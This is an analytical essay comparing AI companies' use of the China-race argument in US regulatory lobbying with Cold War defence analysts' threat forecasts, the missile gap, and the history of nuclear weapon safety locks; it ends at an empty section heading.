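In May 2023 Altman, as OpenAI's chief executive, asked the US Senate to create an agency that would license the most powerful AI models and could withdraw a licence from a company that broke the rules. Two years later, in the same role, he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI.

In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, arguing that the federal government should handle the risks the bill addressed, partly because they concern national security. In March 2025 it sent the Trump administration proposals for a national AI plan, asking for protection from state laws and offering a voluntary partnership with the federal government in their place. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes OpenAI's warning in that submission of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030".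 Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* counts more than 30 references to China in the submission, at least one for every proposal.

Supporting one national licence is consistent with opposing fifty sets of state rules. But in 2025 Altman also objected to federal approval, which he had previously requested.

Altman had raised the rivalry with China before. Transformer recounts a New Yorker report that in 2017 he told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Altman therefore used the rivalry to serve OpenAI's aims at the time, seeking public money six years before he asked for licensing and resisting regulation two years after.

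Commercial interest and politics explain the timing of OpenAI's shift on regulation better than the rivalry narrative does. In 2023 OpenAI was well ahead, and a licensing system would have burdened newcomers more than OpenAI. By 2025 it had strong competitors, several states were writing their own laws, and a new president wanted American dominance in AI. Anthropic faced the same president and shared the rivalry narrative, yet it endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025, so a company can accept the narrative without opposing state laws.

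OpenAI changed its position again in late 2026, calling for shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards work before passing each limit. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI left the first threshold undefined. OpenAI wants common rules because a laboratory that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors. Anthropic's reasoning in February was similar, although the two companies' leaders have quite different views of the world.

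### The China race as a lobbying argument

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri calls the reasoning in OpenAI's submission the "Regulation Sacrifice". In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* he defines this as the view that every month gained by moving faster does more for national security than any reduction in risk that oversight could achieve. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation used similar reasoning, warning that America would otherwise lose the AI race to China. The House of Representatives passed a bill containing the ban in May 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

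Abiri accepts the goal of national security and argues that the sacrifice fails to serve it. The reasoning works only if all three of its assumptions hold:

- Extra speed produces a lasting lead. Abiri replies that AI capabilities spread within months.
- Safety rules slow innovation substantially. He cites research on environmental regulation, which mostly finds small effects on competitiveness and sometimes finds that rules encourage invention.
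- A country is safer if it arrives first without safeguards. He argues that the same unguarded systems would help hostile states and terrorists with cyberattacks and biological weapons.

His second reply is the weakest. A factory that installs a filter can keep producing, but a laboratory that must finish a safety test before release has to wait, so evidence about pollution rules is of little use in estimating the effect of that delay. The first reply can also support the other side. If a rival is only months behind, the leader has no permanent advantage to lose, but even a short delay could lose it first place.

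Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the main proponent of the argument that the race is largely an American story, goes further than Abiri. He calls the idea of a race towards decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction". Transformer's article, which draws on a paper he co-wrote with the article's author, traces the use of the China argument against regulation back to 2018. That year, after a scandal over Facebook users' data, Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead.

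The article's evidence on China concerns the country's priorities. China's main AI plan concentrates on using AI throughout the economy and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The latest five-year plan promises only to "explore development paths" towards general AI. Beijing has not gathered the country's computing power into one project, which a state-led attempt at AGI would probably require. Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, had raised around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

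American companies also cite the race with China to support opposite policies. Anthropic wants strict controls on selling advanced chips to China, so that democracies stay ahead. Nvidia, which sells the chips, argues that America wins by spreading its technology around the world. Each position serves the interests of the company that holds it. Transformer has interests too, and the article discloses that its main funder has close links with Anthropic.

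### Campaign money

The companies and their investors have also spent heavily on elections. During the fight over SB 1047, Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In August 2025 the firm and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, launched Leading the Future, a political action committee that raised over $100 million. It promised to oppose policies that help China gain superiority in AI. Its first target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's main AI safety law. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* cites reporting that OpenAI left key details out of its statements about the committee. Meta set up two committees of its own. In early 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

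The clearest sign that a narrative of civilisational decline is affecting AI oversight is the money Andreessen's firm has spent to defeat the kind of law his essays oppose. Andreessen is an investor and does not run a laboratory or set testing schedules. His investments also give him a financial reason to oppose such laws, so the spending does not establish which motive came first.

Companies can also profit from asking for regulation. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both pressing for more scrutiny of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Amodei argues that a developer cannot withdraw or repair such a model after releasing it. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including Trump adviser David Sacks, replied that such scrutiny could amount to regulatory capture, with safety rules protecting the largest companies from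 competitors. A company's support for a rule is therefore better evidence of caution when the rule would restrict it as much as its rivals.

### Is Chinese capability a good reason to regulate less?

People who take the race seriously can answer that the Chinese government's plans matter less than what Chinese models can do. Several heads of Chinese AI companies say they want to build AGI, and their systems are close enough to American ones to worry American officials. A government that never mentions superintelligence could still end up with it if its companies keep copying and improving on the leading models. Low Chinese spending may also reflect American export controls, which limit how many advanced chips Chinese companies can buy, rather than a lack of ambition.

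This is a good reply to the claim that the race isn't real, but it supports much less deregulation than lobbyists have asked for. If a safety test delays a release by two weeks while the company goes on training its next model, the country's lead shrinks by about two weeks only once, not with each release. A law that makes companies publish safety policies and report accidents may cause no delay. A long halt in training that China did not join would threaten an American lead more, but neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 required one.

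## Cold War defence intellectuals and the pace of the arms build-up

American officials have argued before about whether competition with a rival leaves time for caution. From 1950 to the late 1970s, a small circle of civilian experts repeatedly warned that the Soviet Union was about to overtake the United States and urged a faster build-up of weapons. Historians can now read these experts' secret papers, see what presidents did with their advice, and compare their forecasts with the forces the Soviet Union actually had. Comparable evidence is not yet available for the founders of AI companies.

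### Who the analysts were and who paid them

Many of these defence intellectuals worked at the RAND Corporation in Santa Monica, California. RAND began in 1946 as a military project inside the Douglas Aircraft Company and became an independent nonprofit in 1948, but the Air Force remained its main customer. Its analysts included Bernard Brodie, a political scientist who had argued in 1946 that the main purpose of armed forces must now be to prevent wars; Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematical logician; and Herman Kahn, a physicist. RAND named the Air Force as sponsor on the title page of Brodie's *Escalation and the Nuclear Option* (1965) and added that the views were not official policy. The analysts had considerable freedom to choose their subjects, and some studied how a bomb might explode by accident.

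Paul Nitze, the most persistent of the group, was a Wall Street banker before he joined the government, and he never worked for RAND. In 1950 he ran the State Department's Policy Planning Staff. After leaving office in 1953, he led a graduate school in Washington that relied on foundations and government contracts. *America's Cold Warrior* (Wilson, 2024) describes how he was soon consulting for the CIA while advising the Democrats and attacking the Republican administration. A persuasive warning could therefore win him a senior job under the next president.

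RAND's analysts mostly gave secret briefings to officers, because they thought persuading the Pentagon mattered more than persuading the public. Others sat on presidential commissions, wrote for *Foreign Affairs* or supplied material for candidates' speeches. After John F. Kennedy won the 1960 election, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, hired several RAND analysts, and Nitze became an assistant secretary of defence.

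Military money also built much of Silicon Valley. In *Silicon Valley Goes To War*, Fang reports that Stanford University's income from government contracts and grants rose from under $2 million in 1951 to $8.3 million in 1960. Before the personal computer, the largest employer in the surrounding county was Lockheed's missile and space company.

### NSC-68 and the Korean War

In January 1950, a few months after the first Soviet atomic test and the communist victory in China, President Truman ordered a review of American strategy. Nitze's team delivered it in April as the National Security Council's *NSC 68*. They warned that within four or five years the Soviet Union could launch a devastating surprise atomic attack. In its conclusions, they predicted "a serious decline in the strength of the free world" if current trends continued, and called for a much faster build-up.

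Nitze's *United States Objectives and Programs for National Security (NSC 68)* (1950) states in its opening that the survival of civilisation was at stake in "issues which will not await our deliberations". Karp made almost the same argument about military AI in 2023.

Nitze thought the country needed to spend about $50 billion a year on security, but he left the figure out of the paper. He admitted in 1953 that if he had included it, "we never would have gotten the concurrences". He also said that only 1% of the information in the paper was really secret. Wilson explains that Nitze classified it largely to keep the draft away from Louis Johnson, the defence secretary, who had promised Truman to hold down costs. Nitze worked around Johnson because he was convinced that time was short. Johnson learned of the draft on the morning of a meeting to discuss it, refused to hear its conclusions and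 walked out.

Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, said the purpose of Nitze's paper was to "bludgeon the mass mind" of government, according to an introduction to it. At first it did not persuade Truman, who asked what the programme would cost. The Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers NSC-68* suggests that the paper might have had little effect if North Korea had not invaded South Korea in June. Truman signed it on 30 September. The military budget request rose from less than $13 billion that spring to more than $60 billion in 1951. The Wilson Center's *Korea and the Fear of World War III* recounts that, after China entered the war, officials brought forward the mid-1954 date for completing the build-up.

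Some of Nitze's forecasts were good. In February 1950 he named Korea among the places where Moscow might test American resolve, and Stalin did approve the North Korean attack. His team expected the Soviet Union to have 200 atomic bombs by mid-1954, while Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen later estimated that it had about 150. But the Soviet Union had very few aircraft that could carry the bombs to the United States and return, and historians have found no Soviet plan for the surprise attack he feared.

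Nitze thought Soviet leaders were taking more risks because they were confident that history was on their side, which is almost the opposite of loss framing. He consulted Robert Oppenheimer and James Conant, who were open to the idea that an American build-up might alarm Moscow, but they did not change his mind.

### Wohlstetter and the vulnerable bombers

In 1951 RAND asked Wohlstetter to study where the Air Force should base its nuclear bombers. The existing plan put many of them overseas, close to their targets. He asked how many would survive a Soviet attack, and concluded that a fairly small number of atomic bombs could destroy most of them on the ground. He recommended keeping the bombers in the United States and using foreign airfields mainly for refuelling. The Air Force adopted much of this plan. In a second study in 1956, he and his colleagues argued that Soviet missiles would soon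 make bases at home vulnerable too.

Wohlstetter took the argument to a wider audience in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958). He began by complaining that the shock of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, had almost worn off. He argued that only the weapons that survive a first strike deter an enemy, and that keeping enough of them would take effort and sacrifice. On this reasoning, 40 well-protected missiles could be worth more than 400 exposed ones. Most commentators, by contrast, assumed that neither side would attack because each could always retaliate.

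His warning that the danger was near depended on intelligence he could not check. According to Fred Kaplan's *The Wizards of Armageddon*, a chapter of which appears in Bird and Bird's CIA-published collection *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, contractors such as RAND stopped receiving the government's joint intelligence estimates after 1958, so RAND relied on the Air Force's figures. Its analysts had read that the Soviet Union might soon have 500 intercontinental missiles, and to be careful they checked whether their conclusions held for an attack with only 150 or 250. They did not know that some intelligence agencies expected 50, and the Soviet Union turned out to have four in 1961.

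The Air Force adopted the parts of Wohlstetter's advice that suited it. Spreading bombers over more bases and keeping some in the air justified buying more bombers. The Air Force resisted underground shelters, which would have cost perhaps $10 billion and weakened the case for dispersal and airborne patrols. An article in Air & Space Forces Magazine with the same title as his essay, *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, used his work to argue that deterrent strength "must be overwhelming — not marginal", although his argument was mainly about whether forces could survive an attack rather than how large they were.

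Wohlstetter's idea that nuclear forces must be able to survive an attack has held up better than his sense of urgency. Both superpowers later put missiles in submarines and hardened silos for this reason. But the Soviet missile force that was supposed to make American bombers vulnerable within a few years did not exist.

### How 500 bombers became 500 missiles

The number 500 first appeared in a forecast about Soviet bombers. In July 1955 American attachés in Moscow counted 28 new long-range bombers at an air show. Air Force analysts assumed that the Soviets had about twice as many, that the factory built them in batches of ten, and that a second factory would follow. They also calculated that the Soviets would need about 500 bombers to attack all the targets they presumably wanted to hit. Economists at the CIA then studied the tail numbers and found that the factory was building the bombers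 in batches of five, since there were aircraft numbered 20 to 24 and 30 to 34 but never 25 to 29.

The bomber forecast collapsed in 1957, just as the Soviet Union tested a long-range missile and launched Sputnik. According to Kaplan, the Air Force essentially replaced "bombers" with "ICBMs" (intercontinental ballistic missiles) in its forecast and kept the same number. The CIA accepted the new forecast. Both still assumed that Moscow wanted a force large enough to destroy America's, so when the bombers failed to appear, they expected missiles instead.

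Sputnik also changed the public mood. American Heritage's *Ike Shrugged Sputnik* describes the shock of a country that thought itself inventive and found a supposedly backward rival overtaking it. A month later, on 7 November 1957, the Gaither Committee, named after its first chairman, Rowan Gaither, reported to President Eisenhower. He had asked for a study of civil defence, but the members, including Nitze, widened it to the whole nuclear balance. Nitze later recalled a calculation that a surprise attack by Soviet bombers could destroy 90% of the American bomber force on the ground. The committee recommended about $44 billion of extra spending over five years, more than half of it on fallout shelters, when the annual defence budget was about $38 billion. Snead's *The Gaither Committee, Eisenhower, and the Cold War* (1998) is a history of the episode.

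The forecasts of Soviet missiles fell as American intelligence improved:

| Estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|
| Joint estimate, November 1957 | 500 by the end of 1962, or a year earlier in a crash programme |
| Air Force, February 1960 | About 270 by mid-1961, 200 of them on launchers |
| CIA, February 1960 | About 175 by mid-1961, 140 of them on launchers |
| Army and Navy, February 1960 | 50 by mid-1961 |
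| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers in place |
| Deployed in 1961, by later count | 4 |

The estimates from February 1960 help separate the effects of belief from those of institutional interest. The agencies had much the same evidence, and almost everyone in them believed the Soviet Union was hostile. The Air Force, which wanted thousands of missiles, gave the highest forecast. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. Yet even the lowest was more than ten times too high, and the CIA also overestimated, though it had no missile programme to protect. The shared belief about Soviet aims probably explains why all the agencies erred in the same direction, and institutional interests explain much of the difference between their forecasts.

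Some companies also stood to gain from a larger Soviet threat, including Convair, which made the Atlas, the first American intercontinental missile. In August 1958 Thomas Lanphier, a Convair executive, went with Senator Stuart Symington to tell the director of the CIA that his staff were missing Soviet missile tests. Lanphier reasoned that a country planning to deploy hundreds of missiles must have tested more than six. An intelligence committee searched for the missing tests and found none. Lanphier was right that the two figures were inconsistent, but the mistake was in the forecast of hundreds of missiles.

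### Team B and the Committee on the Present Danger

The same dispute returned in a different form in the 1970s. Wohlstetter argued in 1974 that American intelligence had repeatedly underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would deploy, and many forecasts made in the 1960s, after the missile gap, had been too low. Two years later George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, let outside experts examine the agency's evidence and write competing estimates. The Harvard historian Richard Pipes led the panel on Soviet objectives, usually called Team B, and Nitze was a member.

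The panel concluded that Soviet leaders wanted superiority and believed they could fight and win a nuclear war. It thought the Soviet Union might have 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984. Anne Hessing Cahn, who studied the panel's report after its release, put the actual number at 235. The panel also considered whether the Soviets could find American submarines without listening for them. It had no evidence of such a system, and suggested this might mean the Soviets had already deployed one in secret. In the late 1950s, intelligence officers serving the Air Force's bomber command had similarly claimed that missing Soviet missiles were hidden in barns and monasteries. If analysts treat a lack of evidence as a sign of concealment, failing to find a weapon cannot lower their estimate of the threat.

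In November 1976, Nitze, Pipes and others launched the Committee on the Present Danger to campaign for higher military spending. They took the name from a group that had supported rearmament in 1950. Another group revived the name in 2019 to warn about China. *Will It Be a Cold War Redux* (2021), published by ICAS, a Washington institute that studies US–China relations, examines the committee's history.

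The campaign had little immediate success. President Carter cancelled the B-1 bomber in 1977, and military spending rose substantially only after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979 and Ronald Reagan was elected president in 1980. Reagan was a member of the committee and gave jobs to dozens of its other members. In 1983 the CIA reported that Soviet weapons purchases had barely grown since 1976, the year of Team B's warning. Team B's concern about Soviet missiles still had some basis, because they had become much more accurate and could threaten American missiles in their silos.

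### Where decline entered openly

RAND's analysts seldom wrote about the fate of civilisation. Kaplan thinks Wohlstetter's article succeeded partly because it gave educated readers a respectable way to fear that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead. The article described a mechanical balance that might tip, without invoking a communist conspiracy.

James Burnham made the civilisational argument directly. A former Trotskyist, he had advised the CIA in its early years and became an editor of the conservative magazine *National Review*. In *Suicide of the West* (1964), he observed that Western countries had controlled most of the world in 1914 and had been losing territory ever since. He thought they still had more than enough wealth and weapons to resist, so he concluded that they had lost the will. He called liberalism "the ideology of Western suicide" because it allowed people to see each retreat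 as moral progress. Karp's complaint about engineers who refuse military work closely resembles this lost-will narrative.

Burnham influenced American conservatives, and Reagan gave him the Presidential Medal of Freedom in 1983. But he had much less visible influence than Wohlstetter on where the Air Force based its bombers. A theory that elites have lost their nerve is a reason to spend more on defence, but it is little help in deciding how many missiles to buy or how to protect them.

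Nitze came between the two. In a 1954 speech he listed a loss of "fortitude, restraint, and faith in our own institutions" among the dangers facing the country. Yet he rejected the columnist Joseph Alsop's proposal that same year to attack the communist powers before they became stronger. He argued that even a successful first strike would leave the Soviet Union able to hit the United States with at least 150 atomic weapons, and he thought the idea immoral and unconstitutional. He wanted a rapid build-up so that the country would never face such a choice.

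Eisenhower feared a different kind of decline, warning that the United States could spend itself into oblivion. John Foster Dulles, his secretary of state, quoted Lenin on bankrupting America. Nitze thought this was nonsense, because Americans were richer than any people in history and could afford higher taxes. Eisenhower's fear was a reason to resist expensive programmes such as Gaither's shelters, but also to rely on the threat of nuclear retaliation, which was cheaper than large armies and, in Nitze's view, more dangerous. Nobody could have predicted from a leader's fear of national decline alone whether that leader would want more weapons or fewer.

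### A language for some questions

Carol Cohn, a college teacher who opposed nuclear weapons, joined a summer workshop run by defence intellectuals in 1984 and then spent a year among them. In *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (1987), she described a language of "clean bombs" and "surgical" strikes in which dead civilians were called "collateral damage". She enjoyed learning it, and it gave her a feeling of control. The experts treated her as ignorant or naive when she used ordinary words and took her seriously when she used theirs, but in their language she could no longer say what she wanted. It had no word for peace, and the closest term, "strategic stability", described a relationship between weapons. Analysts could discuss whether missiles would survive an attack much more easily than whether anyone should build them.

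Her account bears on selection, because she arrived as a critic and still found her own questions becoming harder to ask. Working among the analysts changed how she thought, at least for a while. But she was one observer at one centre, she kept her opposition to nuclear weapons, and she did not try to trace the language's effect on any decision.

Sharon Ghamari-Tabrizi's *The Worlds of Herman Kahn* (2005) is about a strategist who spent eleven years at RAND studying weapons and strategy, and who advised the Gaither Committee. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Kahn published a table of possible outcomes of nuclear war for the United States, ranging from 2 million dead and one year of economic recovery to 160 million dead and a century of recovery. He thought it irresponsible not to distinguish between these outcomes.

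Ghamari-Tabrizi argues that because nobody had ever fought a nuclear war, Kahn and his colleagues had to replace experience with simulation and intuition. This gave young civilians an authority that generals could not easily challenge, since the generals had no experience of nuclear war either. Relying on simulation and intuition also made it awkward to ask whether anyone knew enough to produce such figures. Kahn reasonably answered that governments would plan for nuclear war anyway and would do it worse without numbers. But an invented number can be mistaken for a measured one after enough people have repeated it, as happened with the figure of 500 missiles.

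### Did the analysts change anything?

In *Blind Oracles* (2006), the historian Bruce Kuklick argues that defence intellectuals mostly didn't shape the pace of the arms build-up. In his view, politicians decided for their own reasons, and the experts supplied justifications that made the decisions look scientific.

Much of the record supports him. The build-up that NSC-68 called for began only after the Korean War broke out, and the Air Force took the parts of Wohlstetter's advice that helped its budget. Eisenhower listened to the Gaither Committee with little enthusiasm and refused to build the shelters it recommended. Wilson writes that Nitze failed to persuade Eisenhower and Dulles to take drastic action. The president also had better evidence than his critics. He knew about the secret U-2 flights over the Soviet Union, and he had asked an aide to find out why the Soviets had fewer bombers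 than forecast. The aide found that much of the forecast rested on assumptions, including a second factory that the Soviets never built.

The build-up also continued after the Kennedy administration learned that there was no missile gap. By September 1961 the administration knew that the Soviet Union had at most 25 launchers, yet it went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles. David Halberstam reported that when Kennedy asked McNamara why he wanted 950, McNamara replied that it was the smallest number he could take to Congress without getting murdered. If so, domestic politics influenced the size of the force more than any forecast did.

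But the case against Kuklick is also good, because a plan that is ready when a crisis comes can determine how a government uses the crisis. The Korean War explains why Truman spent more, but not why so much of the money went elsewhere. He could have paid only for the fighting in Asia, but he also asked for billions in military aid, most of it for allies in Europe, and began a general rearmament of the kind Nitze had proposed.

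Wohlstetter's first study is harder still for Kuklick to explain. The Air Force did not want to hear that its overseas bases were a mistake, and his team needed about 90 briefings to persuade it. Eisenhower also accepted more of the Gaither Committee's advice than his manner suggested. By the end of his presidency, the bombers were more dispersed, the first Polaris missile submarine was at sea and the first Atlas missiles were in place. Nitze took the credit, Wilson reports, but several of these programmes had started before the committee met.

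Kuklick may also underrate the role of ideas in justifying policy. Nitze wrote NSC-68 in grand language because he thought Congress and the public would otherwise refuse to pay for rearmament. If he was right, a president who already wanted to rearm would still have needed such an argument to do it. The analysts' ideas could then have mattered even when they did not change the president's mind.

Nitze and Wohlstetter could only advise the people who controlled the money and the weapons, whereas Karp and Musk can turn a belief directly into a company decision. Evidence that advisers had little influence is therefore weak evidence that founders' beliefs don't matter.

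### The missile gap and the gap with China

During the missile gap scare of 1957, Americans feared that the Soviet Union was about to be far ahead, when it was actually behind. Today, by contrast, most people who warn about China think the United States is still ahead in AI, but not by much, and the public evidence supports them. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka used test scores to compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best models that companies sell access to. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind. The gap varies by task, and in October the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

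China's progress in AI is in some ways easier to check than Soviet progress in missiles was. No American had seen a Soviet intercontinental missile in the 1950s, so CIA scientists inferred its size and range from radar and radio signals. Today, anyone with enough computing power can download a leading Chinese model and test it. Researchers outside government can repeat the tests, which no one could do with the Air Force's secret estimates. Satellites can also photograph large data centres, as the first spy satellites photographed possible launch sites in 1960 and 1961.

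In other ways it is harder. As *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out, AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and measurements of its abilities are often imprecise. A photograph of a data centre shows little about the models inside it. Raschka compared public models, but laboratories in both countries may have stronger ones that they have not released, and employees of Anthropic and OpenAI say their companies do. A three-month gap in test scores does not mean that China could take the lead in three months, because following someone else's methods is easier than finding new ones.

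The people with the best information about a foreign threat still often have a stake in how it is assessed. The 2026 paper compares the technology industry's lobbying on China with earlier cases in which groups with inside knowledge exaggerated foreign threats. Lanphier of Convair fits that description. So might Jacob Helberg, a former Palantir adviser who has said that China "is racing towards AGI". In 2024 he sat on a commission that advised Congress to fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI first. He later became an under secretary of state. Investors have a growing stake too. Fang notes that venture capital invested in American defence start-ups grew more than tenfold between 2019 and 2024, to about $3 billion.

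A rival's intentions are the hardest thing to measure. American analysts in the 1950s decided what the Soviet Union wanted, worked out how many weapons it would need, and then expected to find them. Someone who infers from China's good models that its government must be racing to superintelligence makes a similar leap. Even if China is not racing now, policies can change faster than a country can build missile silos, and satellite images might show no sign of a decision to race until new data centres went up.

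## Cold War attitudes to weapon safety and arms control, compared with today's companies

Some of the people who feared the Soviet Union most also worked to stop American weapons going off by mistake. For example, Fred Iklé, a sociologist at RAND, wrote a study in 1958 that helped put locks on American nuclear weapons. The Washington Times (2011) called him "a staunch conservative" in its obituary, and Militarist Monitor's *Fred Iklé (1924-2011)* lists him as a former member of the Committee on the Present Danger.

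### Iklé's study of accidental detonation

Sandia, a laboratory in New Mexico, designed the electrical parts of American nuclear weapons. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, describes presenting a warhead for the first American ballistic missiles to Air Force safety officers in January 1958. The warhead's main protection was the guards around it, and the officers concluded that anyone who understood its circuits could detonate it at full power with a few tools and a little time. They thought the same of every other warhead they had examined.

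Iklé's *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (October 1958) proposed locks on the weapons themselves, more use of sensors that keep a warhead from firing in the wrong circumstances, and two people in charge of every critical control. Stevens thinks the study may have been the first to suggest a coded lock sealed inside a warhead, and credits it with helping to start the formal screening of people who handle nuclear weapons.

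In *We Were Lucky After Hiroshima* (2005), Iklé wrote that General Curtis LeMay, who had built up the nuclear bomber force, heard about the study and ordered the Air Force to carry out every recommendation. His account is probably too generous, because the weapons got coded locks only in the 1960s, after Congress and President Kennedy had pressed for them. But LeMay was among the most hawkish American generals, so even partial support from him counts against the idea that hawks did not care about accidents.

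### How the locks work

A nuclear weapon explodes only if electric current passes through several switches and reaches its detonators. A permissive action link is another such switch, which stays open until someone enters the right code.

The idea came partly from demolition charges. A missile warhead can carry a switch that closes when it senses the acceleration of launch, so a technician who touches the wrong wire on the ground can't set it off. But soldiers carry a demolition charge to its target by hand, so nothing as distinctive as a launch happens to it. In 1960 Harold Agnew, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, learned that Sandia's engineers had developed a switch that closed only after receiving a particular series of electrical pulses.

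Late that year Agnew toured NATO bases with members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. They found American bombs on allied aircraft with allied pilots in the cockpit, in one case with only one young American sentry to stop them taking off. Agnew realised that the United States could use the pulse switch to keep control of the bombs, which a sentry could not ensure.

The early electrical locks took a four-digit number. That allows 10,000 combinations, so a thief trying one every ten seconds would find the right one within 28 hours. A skilled thief might also have wired around the lock. Later designs had longer codes and disabled the weapon after too many wrong guesses, and engineers buried the lock deep inside the warhead.

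Sandia kept these locks separate from the switches that guard against accidents because a single device could not do both jobs well. Stevens explains that an accident switch should close as late as possible, after the crew has irrevocably committed the weapon to its target. But troops need to open a lock as soon as the order arrives, so that they are ready to fire.

### What Kennedy ordered and who resisted

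Kennedy stopped sending nuclear weapons to NATO allies until plans for the locks were under way, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. His order of 6 June 1962, in the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), committed the government to buying locks for every nuclear weapon it had sent or would send to NATO commands, including weapons for American forces. It also required the defence secretary to propose a schedule and the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that made the weapons, to start urgent research on better locks.

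Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had given him five options. The cheapest, at $2.9 million, covered missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on allied alert aircraft. Kennedy chose the widest, at about $23 million. Wiesner also listed four possible aims for a lock, in order of technical difficulty:

- stopping one mentally ill person from firing a weapon
- meeting the legal and political requirements for American control
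- preventing unauthorised use by American or allied troops during a crisis or battle
- making a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that seized it.

He thought the available locks would probably stop a lone individual and would deter troops from acting without orders. The locks could not fully protect a stolen weapon until engineers found a way to make the weapon destroy itself when somebody tampered with it.

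The armed services had several objections. Sandia first designed its warhead sensors to respond when a missile re-entered the atmosphere, and an Army officer argued that they might interfere with the Army's own arming equipment at that critical moment. Sandia avoided the dispute by making the sensors respond to launch instead. Its staff also caused offence by calling the sensors "goofproofers", and the Air Force replied that it had no personnel who goofed off. The services insisted on replacing the word "prescribed", which sounded more like an order from civilians, with "permissive".

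General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, made the most serious objection at a secret hearing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962) that September. He said that "we can be disarmed in effect" by a device that engineers had rushed. In a nuclear war, the enemy might destroy the headquarters that held the numbers needed to fire the weapons, leaving American troops unable to use them.

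Wiesner had already partly answered this by pointing out that an unlocking code could reach the troops wherever an order to fire could. Lemnitzer's objection therefore mattered most if commanders expected to fire without hearing from the president. This was plausible, since Eisenhower had secretly authorised some of them to do so in an emergency.

The committee that had pressed for locks also had doubts about using them everywhere. Its chairman, Chet Holifield, wanted them to guard against spies, saboteurs and a "colonel's revolt" in an allied country. He saw no need for them on American ships or on other weapons entirely in American hands. He feared foreigners, whereas Kennedy, in his order, also treated American troops as a possible source of danger.

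The order did not settle how strictly anyone would use the locks. Wiesner had pointed out that a commander could give the code to the American officer guarding the weapon, which would restore the old levels of readiness and control. Something similar may have happened to the Minuteman missiles in the United States. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said that Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, had quietly set the missiles' locks to all zeros. *How likely is a failure of nuclear deterrence* reprints his account of telling Robert McNamara, the former defence secretary, who was "absolutely shocked and outraged". The Air Force has denied ever using such a code.

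### When safety competed with readiness

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used the American nuclear forces to test two theories. According to high-reliability theory, an organisation can run dangerous technology safely if its leaders put safety first, build in backups, train constantly and learn from mistakes. According to normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed, some systems are so complex and have so little slack that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually. Sagan expected to find evidence for high reliability because the military had avoided an accidental nuclear explosion for decades, but the near misses he uncovered persuaded him that Perrow's theory fitted better.

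Several nuclear safety failures happened during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. A guard at a base in Minnesota mistook a bear on the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them. In Montana, crews hurrying to get the first Minuteman missiles ready improvised ways around safeguards against an unauthorised launch.

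A backup for a warning system could itself create a danger. Strategic Air Command kept a bomber circling near the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland so that its crew could report whether an attack had destroyed the radar. In 1968 the bomber on that mission crashed nearby with four hydrogen bombs. If one had exploded and destroyed the radar, commanders might have mistaken the accident for the start of a war.

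None of these incidents led to a nuclear explosion, but the crash at Goldsboro, North Carolina, in January 1961 makes it hard to conclude that the safeguards worked. A bomber on airborne alert broke up and dropped two four-megaton bombs, one of which went through most of its arming sequence as it fell. Reports published by the National Security Archive (2022) show that a single switch in its "safe" position prevented a nuclear explosion. Commanders kept such bombers in the air because they feared a surprise attack on their bases, which Wohlstetter and others had warned about. These flights made the force more likely to survive a war, but they also made accidents more likely in peacetime.

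Safety engineers had trouble getting attention even when they knew what was wrong. In 1974 Sandia's vice-president, Glenn Fowler, wrote that seven types of air-delivered weapon needed to be modified or retired. According to the National Security Archive's account of Stevens's history, the response was mostly delay. In the late 1980s, senior officials were still avoiding questions about one of the weapons, a short-range missile carried by bombers. In 1990, after a senator and the Washington Post took up the issue, Defence Secretary Richard Cheney banned crews from loading the missile on alert bombers in peacetime. By then the Soviet threat was fading and readiness mattered less.

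Donald Cotter was one of the officials who reacted angrily to Sandia's warnings in the 1970s, though Stevens, who was on the other side of the dispute, may exaggerate his anger. As a Sandia engineer, Cotter had championed both the launch sensors and the coded locks. He had since moved to the Pentagon, where he was responsible for the weapons Sandia was criticising. There is no sign that he had changed his mind about the Soviet Union, so his new job probably explains his reaction better than his worldview does.

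### Hawks, pessimists and arms control

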